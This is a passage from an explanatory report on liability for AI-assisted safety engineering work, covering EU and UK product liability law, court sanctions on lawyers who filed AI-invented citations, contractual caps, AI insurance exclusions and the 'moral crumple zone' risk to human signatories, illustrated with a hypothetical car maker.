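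Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many are late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with drafts. Germany published its Act on 27 October. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts can also order third parties such as software providers to disclose evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December. If a country is late, a claimant generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

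The directive doesn't cover nuclear accidents where international conventions already cover liability. It doesn't apply in Great Britain, though Northern Ireland has to implement it, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. In Great Britain, software on its own probably isn't a product under the 1987 Act. In October 2026, the Law Commission proposed counting software and AI systems as products. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and it expects to publish final recommendations in late 2027.

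### Lawyers who cited invented cases

Courts have already dealt with lawyers who signed work containing AI's mistakes. In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled on *Ayinde v Haringey* together with a claim against Qatar National Bank. In the first case, a barrister had cited five cases that didn't exist. In the second, 18 of the 45 cited authorities didn't exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's AI-assisted research. The court said that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. It referred the lawyers to their regulators and found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings, but chose not to start them. Later that year, in *MS (Bangladesh)*, an immigration tribunal also referred a barrister to the regulator over an AI-generated citation.

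These rulings suggest that a court would be unlikely to excuse an engineer who cited a test report that doesn't exist and blamed the tool or a colleague. The High Court also expected the heads of chambers and law firms to take practical steps to prevent such errors, so an engineering manager could face questions as well as the signatory.

The comparison doesn't extend to Marsh's accident. A lawyer can check in a minute whether a case exists, but no similar search will find a hazard that is missing from a list. The court could also find that the lawyers had broken their duty to it without proof that the false citations had changed any result, whereas Marsh has to prove that carelessness caused his injury. And lawyers need a licence that a regulator can take away, but most British engineers don't.

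### Contracts and insurance

Ardley's contracts will determine much of what it can recover from others. Suppliers of general-purpose models typically provide the output "as is", tell customers to check it, and cap their liability at around a year's fees. Suppose Ardley pays £60,000 a year for Calder 4, owes Marsh £4 million, and recalls 30,000 cars at £150 each. A cap of one year's fees would cover 0.7% of its £8.5 million loss.

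Marsh never agreed to those terms, so they don't limit his own claims. English law also prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and other exclusions may have to be reasonable. Many of these contracts, however, choose another country's law. A&O Shearman describes companies in Ardley's position as a "squeezed middle", liable to the people below them in the supply chain and unable to pass the loss to those above. A large car maker might negotiate a higher cap, and should at least ask for notice of known faults and access to logs, which cost the supplier less than an indemnity and may be more useful in court.

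Insurance may not fill the gap. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude injuries arising out of generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drew up a broader exclusion for professional and directors' policies, covering any actual or alleged use of AI. Others, including Munich Re, sell cover for AI errors. An exclusion written with chatbots in mind could apply to Marsh's claim if an insurer can argue that his injury "arose out of" the drafting tool. The insurer would then have Ardley's own disclosure as evidence, which is a strong reason to agree the policy wording with the insurer before the first draft of the case. Clyde & Co also advise insurers to consider how their policies deal with AI.

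### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had only limited control over it. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, after which much of the attention went to the operators and pilots.

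Tarrant could easily become one. He signed, his name is on the front page, and "the approver failed to spot the radar" is a simpler story than how Ardley decided to let a model search first.

People usually reply that a named signatory has both the power to refuse and a personal reason to use it, and that without one, everyone can assume someone else has checked. That is a good reason to require a signature, but the people who signed the Nimrod safety case had that power and didn't use it. If Tarrant has only an afternoon for the review, the threat of blame won't help him find the bracket, and may only lead him to keep tidier records.

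Compensation law mostly avoids Elish's problem, because Ardley pays Marsh whether or not Tarrant was careless. Criminal law treats individuals less evenly. Under sections 26 and 27 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a company nominates an individual as responsible for its safety information. If the information is false, the nominee can be guilty along with the company, and the court ignores the company's own due diligence defence when deciding whether the nominee is guilty. To avoid conviction, nominees have to prove that they took all reasonable precautions themselves. A senior manager who isn't the nominee is guilty only if the prosecution proves that they consented to the offence or connived in it.

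If Tarrant were the nominee, he would therefore have to prove that he was diligent. The manager who cut his review from a week to an afternoon would probably escape liability, because that manager never knew the information was false. The manager could more easily be liable under the 1974 Act, because neglect is enough under section 37. Before accepting a nomination, Tarrant should get written confirmation of his review time and his right to delay the launch from the person who could take them away.
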